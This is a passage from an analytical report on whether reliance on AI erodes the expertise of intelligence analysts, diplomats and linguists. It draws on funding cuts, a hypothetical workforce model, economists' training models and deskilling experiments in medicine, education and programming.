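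Congress provided the same amount for 2026. *How Trump's Pocket Rescissions Could Affect Higher Ed* (Blake, 2026) reports that the department merged its domestic programmes into a single competition, gave universities 25 days to apply and expected to make about 50 awards. It held no competition for FLAS fellowships. On 25 September the White House cancelled $70 million of the $85 million through a "pocket rescission", notifying Congress so late in the financial year that the money expires before lawmakers can vote. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, has twice called the method illegal, and the Supreme Court has not ruled on its merits. Education Week's *Trump, Bucking Congress Yet Again, Cancels $100 Million for Education* (2026) reports that the White House called the spending "wasteful and harmful" and linked it to illegal immigration and diversity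 initiatives. The White House did not justify the cut by arguing that machines can translate or that agencies need fewer linguists.

These cuts could still make agencies depend more on AI, because a translation system is an obvious substitute for linguists they cannot find. Fanta Aw, who heads NAFSA, an association of international educators, told Blake that Title VI programmes had helped people become fluent in Urdu and Farsi after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when intelligence agencies were short of people who spoke those languages. Her members benefit from the funding, so she is not a neutral witness. WFAE's *Two NC members of Congress push federal support for foreign language education* (2026) reports that two members of Congress have proposed a bill to renew Title VI. Agencies could also pay universities directly to keep teaching rare languages.

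### How a hiring cut reaches the corps

A simple model shows why a smaller intake does its damage late. Next year's specialists equal this year's, less attrition, plus the trainees hired L years ago who now qualify:

S(t + 1) = (1 − a) × S(t) + H(t − L)

S is the number of specialists, a the attrition rate, H the number of trainees hired each year, and L the length of training in years. The figures that follow are hypothetical.

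A corps of 600 specialists with annual attrition of 8% loses 48 people a year. If it takes in 48 trainees a year and all of them qualify after seven years of training, the corps stays at 600.

In year 0 managers halve the intake to 24. The corps remains at 600 until year 7, because everyone who qualifies before then joined before the cut. The agency saves money from the start, as the number in training drops from 336 to 168 over those seven years. Once the smaller classes begin to qualify, the corps falls to 576 in year 8 and to about 498 in year 12.

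If managers now become alarmed and restore the full intake, the corps will still shrink, to about 410 in year 19. The small classes hired in years 5 to 11 are still in training, and no larger class will be ready for another seven years. The corps will lose nearly as many people after the intake is restored as it lost before.

Shorter training would limit the damage. With three years of training instead of seven, the corps would drop below 500 in year 8. If managers restored the intake then, the corps would reach its low of about 454 in year 11. Training time matters here mainly because it determines how many small classes the agency hires before anyone sees a problem.

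If attrition instead rises to 12% in year 0 while intake stays at 48, the corps falls to 576 a year later and to about 482 by year 7. Managers would see that decline, but a hiring cut is easier to overlook unless they count trainees as well as specialists.

In the model, specialists are interchangeable, but an actual agency that loses a sixth of its corps may keep all its China analysts and lose both its Pashto speakers. Attrition would probably also rise above 8%, because each remaining specialist would have to cover more countries.

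### Why output can look healthy

The same arithmetic can describe a loss of skill in a corps that does not shrink. Suppose the agency keeps hiring 48 trainees a year, but from year 0 onwards half of each class never learns to work without AI. The agency still has 600 specialists every year, but by year 12 about 498 of them could make an independent check, the same number as if managers had halved the intake.

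Managers would have trouble noticing this loss of expertise from the agency's output. They can count assessments and see whether they arrive on time and read well, and AI helps with all of that. Most drafts are presumably accurate enough that reviewers would approve them whether or not they could have worked out the answer from the raw reports. When a draft is wrong, a reviewer who lacks that skill approves it, and nothing shows that the check failed until events expose the mistake. With fewer specialists to dissent, the agency may even look better. The 2002 estimate on Iraq, for example, would have seemed more certain without the Energy Department's dissent.

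*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) makes a similar argument about high-stakes professions in general. Stable results in these professions may hide a decline in the training that produces people able to verify those results. As those people become scarce, each check costs more, so employers check less.

These routes also reinforce one another. Analysts who are out of practice teach less and have less reason to doubt an AI's draft. Trainees who get fewer corrections from mentors ask the AI instead, which makes mentors look dispensable. Hiring fewer language graduates can lead universities to close courses, which leaves agencies with weaker applicants who need longer training and more help from AI. Each of these decisions can be sensible, because AI is the best help available when a manager makes it. A conspicuous intelligence failure or a budget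 that protects trainees could break this cycle, and some of the links may prove weak in practice.

### What economists' models add

Economists have begun to model the same problem, mostly for private firms. Luis Garicano of the London School of Economics starts from Gary Becker's observation that employers will not pay to teach skills that a worker can take to a rival. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, he explains that professional firms can still train juniors because the juniors bring in income while they learn. A law firm can bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour. If AI reviews the contracts, the firm loses the income that paid for the training.

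*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) models one senior and one junior. The junior has no money to pay for training and cannot credibly promise to pay later, so he pays by accepting a wage below the value of his work. AI makes his basic work worthless but may make a fully trained expert more productive. The outcome depends on the output of a fully trained graduate divided by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If this ratio exceeds e (about 2.72), training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI. If AI improves until the ratio falls to 2, that guarantee is gone, the senior has less knowledge left to sell, and the training gets shorter. Further progress in AI could end the arrangement altogether.

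*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models a whole economy in which people are novices first and experts later. A novice acquires the skill of the expert he works beside. He has no savings and cannot accept a wage below zero, so he can offer a good mentor only his labour. When machines take over some routine tasks, output rises at once, but the best experts need fewer novices, and some of these end up with worse mentors. Growth can then slow permanently, even if the number of entry-level jobs does not fall. The effect reverses if automation lets the best experts run so many more projects that they take on more novices overall. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the pessimistic case better, but acknowledges that nobody has yet tracked where the displaced juniors go.

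Both models assume a market failure in which juniors cannot borrow to pay for their training. In *Immiserizing Automation*, Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026) assume that juniors can borrow and that all markets work perfectly, but they still find that automating junior tasks lowers long-run output if it saves only a little money. Automation reduces pay early in a career and raises it later. Because people value early income more, fewer choose careers that depend on experience. Those who are already senior gain. The economists tested this mechanism on American industries that introduced robots. Where robots mainly did junior tasks, employment fell more, the average age of the workforce rose and the pay gap between old and young widened. However, the economists calculated that, for realistic cost savings, robots raised total output.

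Afrouzi and colleagues reach a more mixed result. In their model, workers learn in proportion to the number of tasks left for people, and managers use AI to create new tasks. Where there is a lot to learn on the job, the economy can settle into either of two states. In one, cheaper AI leads to more new tasks and more learning. In the other, it pushes learning towards zero, which they call a "human-capital trap". Firms earn about the same profit in both, so they could not tell from their accounts which state they were in. No single firm can move the economy from one state to the other, because the skills it teaches benefit the whole industry.

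Friebel and colleagues use an equation for the number of senior workers much like the one above, except that juniors qualify with a certain probability each year instead of after a fixed time. If AI makes workers more productive, firms freeze junior hiring, which creates a "lost cohort" and later a shortage of seniors. Hiring then surges, and the numbers may swing several times before the old ratio of juniors to seniors returns. If AI makes juniors learn faster, the ratio falls permanently, but this does no harm because a smaller intake then yields enough seniors. One therefore can't tell whether a fall in junior hiring is harmful without knowing how well the remaining juniors are learning.

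These results about firms apply only partly to governments. An agency does not need to profit from its trainees, so it can keep training them at a loss for as long as legislators fund it, which removes the central problem in Garicano and Rayo's model. But there is no outside market for experienced, security-cleared analysts of North Korea. Friebel and colleagues find that firms whose senior staff are most valuable where they trained hire only from within and cannot fill gaps from outside. An intelligence agency resembles these firms more than most companies do. The value of its experts' work is also harder to measure, because much of it lies in preventing mistakes.

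### The opposite route

AI might also deepen expertise by taking over the sifting and leaving specialists more time for original documents, travel and difficult questions, as the CIA hopes. Autor and Thompson (2026) argue in *Beyond Job Displacement* that the effect of automation depends on which tasks it removes. When it removes the simpler ones, the remaining work demands more expertise, less expert workers drop out and pay rises. When it removes the most complex ones, more people can do the job and expertise loses value. By this reasoning, AI that sorts cables should make a good analyst worth more. But the CIA also plans to have AI help draft key judgments, which looks more like removing the most complex tasks.

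Autor and Thompson's optimistic argument explains why experts would be in demand even if AI did the simple tasks, but the trainees who drop out because that work has gone would have become the next experts. The agency has to train them in some other way, and AI may help. Friebel and colleagues cite studies in which novices gained the most from AI and quickly narrowed the gap with the best performers, and another in which students who relied on it did worse once they had to work alone. A trainee who asks a tutor program to explain an allusion in a Persian editorial may learn faster than one who waits for a busy colleague, but may learn nothing by asking only for a translation.

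AI also creates new work. After a search like the Defense Intelligence Agency's for fentanyl traffickers, someone has to judge whether the names it turns up are significant. Trainees could learn from such work, much as they do in the better of the two states that Afrouzi and colleagues describe.

Faster learning would not by itself make up for a smaller intake. If AI cut training from seven years to five while the agency kept hiring 48 people a year, two extra classes, or 96 specialists, would qualify early. Attrition would gradually erase this one-time gain and bring the corps back to 600. If the agency hired only 24 people a year and 8% of specialists left annually, the corps would shrink toward 300 however fast the trainees learned.

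## What has automation done to skill in other professions?

People who use AI for part of a task often do worse at it when they no longer have the AI. Several experiments have found this among students, programmers and online volunteers, most of whom had used a chatbot for between ten minutes and a few lessons. There is much less evidence that experienced professionals lose a skill they already have. Most of it comes from one study of Polish doctors, and a later trial in Norway did not find the same loss.

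### Doctors who look for polyps

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, polyps that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Hospitals use it to measure skill, because a higher rate goes with better protection against bowel cancer. AI systems mark possible polyps on the screen while the doctor looks, and they have raised the rate in many randomised trials.

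Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, measured how well doctors performed colonoscopies without AI. Four Polish centres installed an AI system in late 2021 for a trial in which the examination date determined whether the AI was on. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before installation with those in the three months after it. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and they averaged nearly 28 years' experience, so if their skill did decline, long experience did not prevent it.

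The figures also raise doubts about how much the AI helped. With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. Comparing days with and without it would suggest a gain of about three percentage points, but the doctors had apparently done at least as well before they had any AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that this explains part of the benefit reported in earlier randomised trials.

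But the centres' workload also changed in those months. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which allowed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, about half of them with AI. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come. They also had no record of withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while removing the camera. The doctors may have hurried because they had 74% more examinations to do.

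The drop was also uneven. The five female doctors' rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 male doctors' rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest at the start. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

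*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the objections that other doctors published. One is that the number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not fall (0.062 before and 0.063 after), which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection seems weaker than the others because the doctors studied found only about 90 advanced adenomas. These are also usually larger than other adenomas, and a less careful doctor would presumably miss the small ones first.

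*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Norway that avoided some of these problems. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across, a simpler measure that needs no laboratory analysis. The six experienced doctors found such a polyp in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then back to 36.3%. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before AI.

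The trial was too small to rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. In Poland, the odds ratio was 0.69, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.89. These ranges overlap, so both results are compatible with a real decline that is smaller than the Polish estimate. The experienced Norwegians had also gained nothing from using the AI, so they may never have relied on it much, which would have limited any loss of skill. The less experienced group was about 17 months further into the study by the last phase, so ordinary improvement with practice could have hidden some harm. One of them did only 14 examinations in that phase.

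The two teams also tested different situations. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear some time after doctors stop using AI.

Reviews published in 2026 interpret this evidence differently. *Augmentation or erosion?* (October) found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in the Polish study, and called it an early signal. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* (July) takes the risk more seriously, saying that such degradation "may indeed occur". *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* is the most sceptical. It describes the field evidence for weaker unaided performance as one contested study, a precedent from aviation and some small or correlational findings, and adds that research on earlier technologies mostly supports the opposite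 conclusion.

### Lost skill or less effort?

If the effect wears off once the AI is removed, the Polish doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues think that people who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they have to decide without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less during colonoscopies with AI, and another in which physicians reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support.

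*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation. It reports three randomised trials with 1,222 ordinary volunteers, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. In the first, 354 people worked through 12 fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with the solutions, and could get one by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. People who had used it solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

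The true gap is probably smaller. To exclude people who could not do fractions, the researchers had dropped everyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. But someone with the AI could pass this test without knowing any arithmetic. The AI group kept 185 of its 191 members and the control group only 120 of 163, so more weak participants stayed in the AI group.

Liu and colleagues saw the problem and repeated the experiment with 667 people, first screening them on easy problems they had to solve alone. This time the AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the control group 77%. The difference was still statistically significant but only about a third as large as before, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. The third trial, on reading comprehension, showed the same general pattern.

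The control group had benefited from more practice on the earlier problems, and some of the AI users also seem to have stopped trying. The AI group's lower scores do not reflect forgetting, since adults do not forget how to do fractions in a quarter of an hour. In the second trial, 61% of the AI users said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as the control group.

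These results do not show that asking for hints protects people, because participants chose how to use the AI. The 12% who said they had ignored it solved 89% of the final problems, a higher share than people who never had it. Ignoring the AI would not have improved their fractions, so they were probably more motivated or more able to begin with, even though the groups' scores on the screening problems had not differed significantly. Participants also had little reason to make an effort, because their pay did not depend on correct answers.

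*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a similar experiment with logic puzzles. People asked a simulated assistant for help more often when each request cost them less, and those who asked did worse after it was removed. Here too, struggling participants may have been more likely to ask. The paper concludes that how much people think for themselves while they have the AI matters more than whether they use it.

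The difference between losing a skill and making less effort matters to an employer. A doctor who has grown inattentive and one who can no longer recognise a flat adenoma will both miss it during an examination, but the first could in principle be attentive again the next day, while the second needs retraining.

### Learning with the answers at hand

The evidence is stronger for people who are still learning. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reports the best-known experiment, which involved nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes at a large high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. The pupils practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions and then took a test without help. One group practised with a chatbot much like ChatGPT. A second used a version that drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers, and a control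 group had only traditional resources such as the textbook, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

Pupils with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than the control group, who practised alone, but scored 17% worse on the test, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. Pupils with the hint-giving tutor solved 127% more practice problems than the control group and did about as well on the test. The researchers' working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), says that pupils tried to use the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch".

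This is better evidence than Liu's comparison of people who asked for answers with people who asked for hints, because the pupils did not choose which chatbot they got. But it covers only one school, one subject and a few lessons, and cannot show whether pupils would have caught up by the end of the year. Pupils who used the tutor did far better in practice but learned no more than those who used a textbook, so a teacher who saw only the practice results would have overestimated how much the tutor helped them learn.

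Other researchers have since reported similar harm. Liu and colleagues mention a 2025 experiment by Barcaui in which undergraduates who had used AI in their coursework did worse for some time afterwards. FutureEd describes a June 2026 working paper, "Faster Completion, Less Learning", which also suggests similar harm but has not been peer reviewed.

Working adults are closer to the trainees who might join an agency. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers, most with at least four years' coding experience, to learn Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. None had used it before. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. All then took a quiz without AI.

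Those who used AI scored about four points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap the paper reports as 17%. On average they did not finish significantly faster, although all 26 of them finished the second task and four people in the other group did not. Some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant. The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they worked.

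| How they used the AI | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Kept asking it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |

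The two people with the highest score let the AI write the code, as the four in the first row did, but then asked it questions until they understood the result. Typing the code by hand instead of pasting it made no noticeable difference to what people learned. Each row covers only two to seven people, who chose their own methods, so the table can only suggest what might help. For example, the four who kept asking for fixes may have done badly because they were already confused.

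In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, Goedecke objects to readers who treat Shen and Tamkin's paper as proof that AI makes people slower and dumber. His caution seems right. The study lasted about an hour, and participants were paid a flat fee and told to work as fast as they could, so they had less reason to learn Trio than someone whose job depended on it. Shen and Tamkin also point out that they did not compare AI with help from a person. A colleague who just supplies the answer might do as much harm.

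The researchers had trouble finding people who would work without AI. In their first pilot study, 35% of the group that was supposed to work without it used it anyway, and about a quarter did so in the second, after stricter instructions. The researchers then switched to another recruitment platform and recorded participants' screens. Other researchers who rely on volunteers at home may be underestimating the effect of AI because some of their "unaided" participants used AI.

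### Catching the machine's mistakes

An employer might not mind if staff forget how to do a task that a machine does well, as long as they notice the machine's errors. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence that it is wrong, makes errors hard to notice even for people with the necessary knowledge. The mammogram experiment suggests that this is partly because physicians look less carefully when they expect help. People who learned their work with AI may also lack the knowledge to recognize an error.

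In Shen and Tamkin's quiz, the AI users fell furthest behind on debugging, or finding and diagnosing errors in code. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors while doing the tasks, while the typical AI user ran into one. The programmers without AI also met many more errors caused by misunderstanding how the Trio library works, and they had to understand the library to fix them. Shen and Tamkin think this explains the gap, and worry that as AI writes more code, the people supervising it will not have learned to find its mistakes.

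A coding agent edits a user's files directly, so it takes over even more of the work than a chatbot. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a web page for a variant of tic-tac-toe. About half had an agent. The others had a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students then answered questions about their own code, seeing only the parts the researchers showed them. Finally, they added new features with only the limited chatbot to help.

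Students who used the agent finished the first task faster and more accurately than the others but understood their code much less. Their advantage mostly disappeared when they had to extend the code, even though they started that stage with better code. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse. They had been able to approve or reject each change and had received summaries of what the agent did, but this did not make up for not having written the code. The students who accepted changes automatically or pasted in the task description as a prompt understood the least.

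Students who knew more about web development at the start understood their code better, whether or not they had an agent. But among students who used the agent, those who knew less submitted first versions that were just as accurate, so an examiner could not have told from the code which students would be able to spot a fault in it. When the agent's users later extended their code, prior knowledge no longer gave them a clear advantage.

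Shen and Tamkin found that AI users scored lower at every level of programming experience, including seven years or more. But all of them were new to Trio, so the result is better evidence of how experts learn new material than of whether they can still catch mistakes in their own field. A stronger test would give experts flawed machine output in work they know well and measure how often they correct it.

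Users can know that a tool reduces their understanding and still prefer it. Balepur's students said they understood their code less well when they used the agent, but they liked the agent better because it was quick and easy. The experiment does not show how employees would behave, since the students were earning extra course credit and nobody had told them they would be asked about the code. A programmer who has to maintain a system for years has more reason to understand it than the students did.

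### People who kept or gained skill

Some groups have been no less skilled after a period of working with AI. Pedersen and colleagues discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which endoscopists' detection rates without AI did not fall after their hospital introduced it. Those who had been good at finding adenomas improved faster, while the weaker ones showed no significant change. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called this a "reassuring signal". Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious, because over three years doctors may improve or decline for reasons unrelated to AI.

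Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI from the start did better on measures of quality when they later worked independently than doctors with conventional training. The school experiments would have suggested the opposite. The difference may be that an AI that marks a polyp trains the eye by immediately showing doctors what they have overlooked, whereas a chatbot that solves an equation lets pupils avoid working it out. But the study involved only six doctors and relied on past records, so individual differences between them could easily account for the result.

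AI-written help can also teach mathematics. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, randomly assigned 274 learners to receive hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no help. Only the group with ChatGPT's hints learned significantly more than the group without help, though its advantage over the group with human hints was not statistically significant. Learners saw ChatGPT's hints but could not ask it to do the exercises for them.

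Chatbots that hold back answers have done less well. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested feedback meant to stop people from handing their work to an AI assistant. The feedback reduced how often they asked for answers and may have preserved their learning, but getting them to do better than people who had never used AI remained a challenge. The paper finds the same in earlier work on assistants that ask guiding questions or restrict their answers, and the Turkish tutor fits this pattern. Such designs can evidently prevent harm, but it is less clear that they build more skill than ordinary practice does.

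Some workers neither gain nor lose skill when they use AI. Shen and Tamkin cite a study of consultants without technical training who could do data science with AI, but not once it was taken away. The study compares the AI to an "exoskeleton". The consultants were no worse off than before, but an employer that had let its data scientists go in the meantime would be in trouble.

### What separates the losses from the gains

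The clearest difference is in how much of the work people still did. The Turkish pupils did worse when the chatbot gave them answers but not when it gave them hints, and researchers had assigned them to one or the other at random. The other experiments are weaker evidence for the same conclusion, because the people who asked good questions chose to do so. An organisation that only tells its staff to ask for explanations may therefore benefit less than these results suggest, since the staff who follow the advice may be the ones who would have learned anyway.

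The model or subject seems to matter less. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a May 2026 meta-analysis, found no significant differences in AI's effect between disciplines, between shorter and longer courses, or between older and newer versions of ChatGPT. That may be partly because there were few studies of each kind.

People who already have a skill also seem to be safer than those still acquiring it, at least over the periods studied. The Norwegian specialists did about as well after AI as before, while programmers who used AI to work with a new library had learned less within the hour. The Polish result is the main reason to doubt this. None of the researchers followed the same professionals through a decade of daily use, which is how most people would expect a skill to decay. The experiments are short because long ones are expensive and because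 it is getting hard to find a comparison group that does not use AI.

Expecting to work without AI later may also protect people's skills. Balepur's students did not know they would be questioned about their code. Liu's volunteers had been told they would have the AI for some of the problems, but not when they would lose it. Competitive programmers who hope to reach the top contests know from the start that they will have to work without it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Codeforces is a website for programming practice and contests that does not enforce any limits on AI. Some of the users went on to the International Olympiad in Informatics or its university equivalent, which ban AI and supervise contestants in person.

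Yao distinguishes programmers who use AI to replace practice from those who use it to get more out of practice. Both groups can submit equally good work on Codeforces. The qualifying rounds for the supervised contests may admit only the second group. The records are consistent with this but do not prove it, because Yao infers how people used AI from their practice records, and those who reach an olympiad are unusually determined. If Yao is right, an employer cannot tell the two groups apart by the quality of their daily work and has to test them without AI.

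## Do those findings apply to intelligence analysts and diplomats?

The findings probably apply to some of what analysts and diplomats do. Reading a foreign newspaper resembles the tasks on which researchers have measured losses, because people do it every day and can soon find out whether they understood it. Judging what a foreign government will do next year is much less like those tasks. No agency appears to have published measurements of how well its analysts or diplomats work without AI, so any answer has to rely on comparisons with other skilled work, the experience of linguists, and experiments with people who do neither job.

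### When experience turns into skill

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describe an analyst's tasks as "sensemaking", or using expertise to try to understand the material. Years of sensemaking do not always make a person good at it. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to work out when experience does produce skill. Kahneman had spent much of his career studying experts' mistakes, and Klein their successes. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions. The setting must be regular enough to be predictable, and the person must have had the opportunity to learn its regularities.

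Klein's firefighters met both conditions. Commanders at a fire usually considered only one course of action, imagined how it would turn out, and changed it if they saw a problem. They could do this because they had learned to recognise many patterns over more than ten years. Nurses in neonatal intensive care could likewise detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive. At first they could not explain how, but researchers questioned them closely about particular cases and found signs that were missing from the medical literature, a few of them the opposite of those in adults. Other nurses now learn these signs in a training programme. This is encouraging for an agency that wants to preserve a retiring specialist's tacit knowledge, although the nurses had blood tests that soon showed whether they were right.

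Kahneman's early work met neither condition. In the Israeli army he interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would perform. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but his feeling of certainty remained.

Intelligence analysts do both kinds of work. A centrifuge rotor obeys the same physics in Iraq as in Tennessee, so the Energy Department's specialists could build up reliable knowledge of rotors. Predicting a distant political event is closer to Kahneman's interviews. A Margin Notes summary of the two psychologists' argument lists medicine among the regular environments and long-term political events among those with "zero-validity", where even the best intuitions are no better than guesses. If so, AI cannot do much damage to analysts' skill at long-range political prediction, because they have little of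 that skill to lose. But skill is possible even when outcomes are uncertain. A good poker player loses many hands but still makes choices that improve the odds, and an analyst may do the same when forecasting next month's events.

Analysts also have more time than firefighters. War on the Rocks' *The Limits of Intuition* points out that analysts who support senior commanders and policymakers mostly deal with longer-term issues, and recommends tradecraft standards to reduce the biases that come with intuition. But analysts need subject knowledge to apply those standards. An analyst listing alternative explanations for a shipment of aluminium tubes, for example, needs to have heard of the Nasser 81 rocket, which uses such tubes.

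### How the work compares with flying and endoscopy

| | Flying an airliner | Endoscopy | Intelligence analysis | Diplomacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often people use the skill | Manual flying, mostly around take-off and landing | Every examination | Reading and drafting daily; overturning an accepted view rarely | Meetings and cables daily; crisis negotiations rarely |
| When they learn the result | Within seconds | Within days for a polyp they remove; years later or never for one they miss | After months or years, or never | At once for a counterpart's reaction; after years for a policy |
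| Whether an adversary deceives them | Hardly ever | No | Often | Often |
| How employers can test them | Simulators | Detection rates | Language tests, but no accepted test of judgement | Language tests, but no accepted test of judgement |

Frequent practice would normally protect an analyst's skills, but agencies are giving AI some of the most frequent tasks, such as translating, sorting reports and drafting. An endoscopist with AI still has to steer the camera and look at the screen in every examination, whereas an analyst with a good summary may never open the original. In this respect the colonoscopy studies may understate the risk to analysts. Analysts seldom practise overturning an accepted view, even without AI, but they can do it only if routine reading has given them enough background to notice that something is wrong.

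Intelligence analysts get poorer feedback than doctors, although doctors do not always get it either. A laboratory tells a doctor what kind of polyp was removed, but nobody reports the polyps the doctor missed. Analysts got the tubes in 2001 but had no firm answer about their purpose until after the invasion of Iraq. Sometimes analysts never learn whether they were right. If a warning leads a government to deter an attack, nobody can be sure that the attack was coming.

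Larrick and Feiler write in *Expertise in Decision Making* that experience makes someone an expert only if it provides immediate and accurate feedback, which is possible only when the task is predictable. Analysts may therefore have learned less from experience than their seniority suggests, which would leave less expertise for AI to erode. Poor feedback also makes any erosion harder to detect. The Polish researchers could see a drop in doctors' performance within three months, but an agency that looked only at whether its assessments came true might need a decade to see a similar drop among its analysts.

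The medical and classroom findings are least reliable as a guide when an adversary is trying to deceive the analyst. Nobody was trying to mislead the doctors who used polyp-detection software or the programmers in the experiments. A foreign government that learned how an AI system selects reports could tailor what it lets the system find, and if several agencies used the same system, the same deception could mislead them all. Specialists who can check the evidence independently are therefore more valuable in intelligence than in a field without an adversary.

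But awareness of deception does not always help experts. The CIA's analysts dismissed the evidence for rockets as a probable Iraqi cover story. AI could also catch some deceptions that people miss or catch late. Software could have checked the dates and official titles in the Niger documents against public records as soon as the embassy received them.

Analysts' skill is also hard to test. An agency could give analysts the raw reports from an old case and see what they conclude, but experienced analysts might remember the outcome, and a good score on a few cases could be luck. Kahneman and Klein observe that when researchers have no objective measure, they usually identify experts by asking their peers. But in 2002 other agencies treated the Army's rocket analysts as the authorities, and those analysts were badly wrong. Analysts' own confidence is no better a guide, as Kahneman's interviews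 showed.

AI might make analysis easier to test. An article in The Cipher Brief suggests that analysts could use it to record every step of their work in a searchable log, including steps left out of the finished assessment. A supervisor could check the log years later to see whether the analyst had reasoned well or been lucky. The log would have to distinguish the analyst's steps from the AI's, because otherwise it would show how well the AI reasons instead of how well the analyst does.

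Diplomats are probably less likely than analysts to lose their skills, at least those they use in person. They get much of their practice by talking to people, and they can see at once when a proposal offends someone. Their knowledge of local conditions is more at risk if they stop gathering it themselves. In *Contextual Judgement in the Age of AI*, Turekian, Gabel and Martin (2026) imagine a student who uses AI to evaluate a vaccination strategy. The resulting evaluation is clear and logical, but it is wrong because it overlooks unreliable refrigeration, power cuts and low public trust. A diplomat who had lived in the country would probably have thought of the power cuts. Turekian and colleagues worry that AI may be weakening the system that used to produce this kind of judgement, but their example is invented and does not show that this has happened.

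The findings on programmers may be the most relevant to analysts who edit machine-written drafts. Balepur's students could hand in accurate code that they did not understand, just as an analyst could approve a sound paper without being able to defend it. The danger is probably greater for analysts, because faulty code often fails when run, while a faulty assessment can look fine for years.

### What has happened to linguists

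Linguists are the closest existing case, since US agencies have funded research on machine translation since the 1950s and now use it on a large scale. The National Security Agency's Human Language Technology program identifies speakers and translates automatically in more than 90 languages, according to a separate opinion article in The Cipher Brief. Analysts let the system sort through millions of intercepted communications and concentrate on the small part that seems relevant. The article does not give error rates.

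This system determines which calls linguists hear, and therefore what they learn from. It does not simply replace them, since no workforce could listen to millions of calls. Suppose that it screens a million calls, of which 1,000 matter, and passes on 10,000, including 950 of the important ones. The linguists will quickly notice that most of the calls they receive are irrelevant, but not that the system rejected 50 important ones. To find even one of those among the 990,000 rejected calls, they would have to listen to about 20,000 on average. These numbers are hypothetical, but the same problem would arise with any system that rejects far more than it passes on.

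Translation systems would probably miss more calls in some languages than in others, because they learn from large collections of text and some languages have little. Dialects cause similar trouble. Arabic newspapers use a standard written language, but people on the telephone speak dialects so different that a Moroccan and an Iraqi may struggle to understand each other. An agency is also likely to have few linguists in rarer languages, so few people could check the system's work in the languages where it most needs checking.

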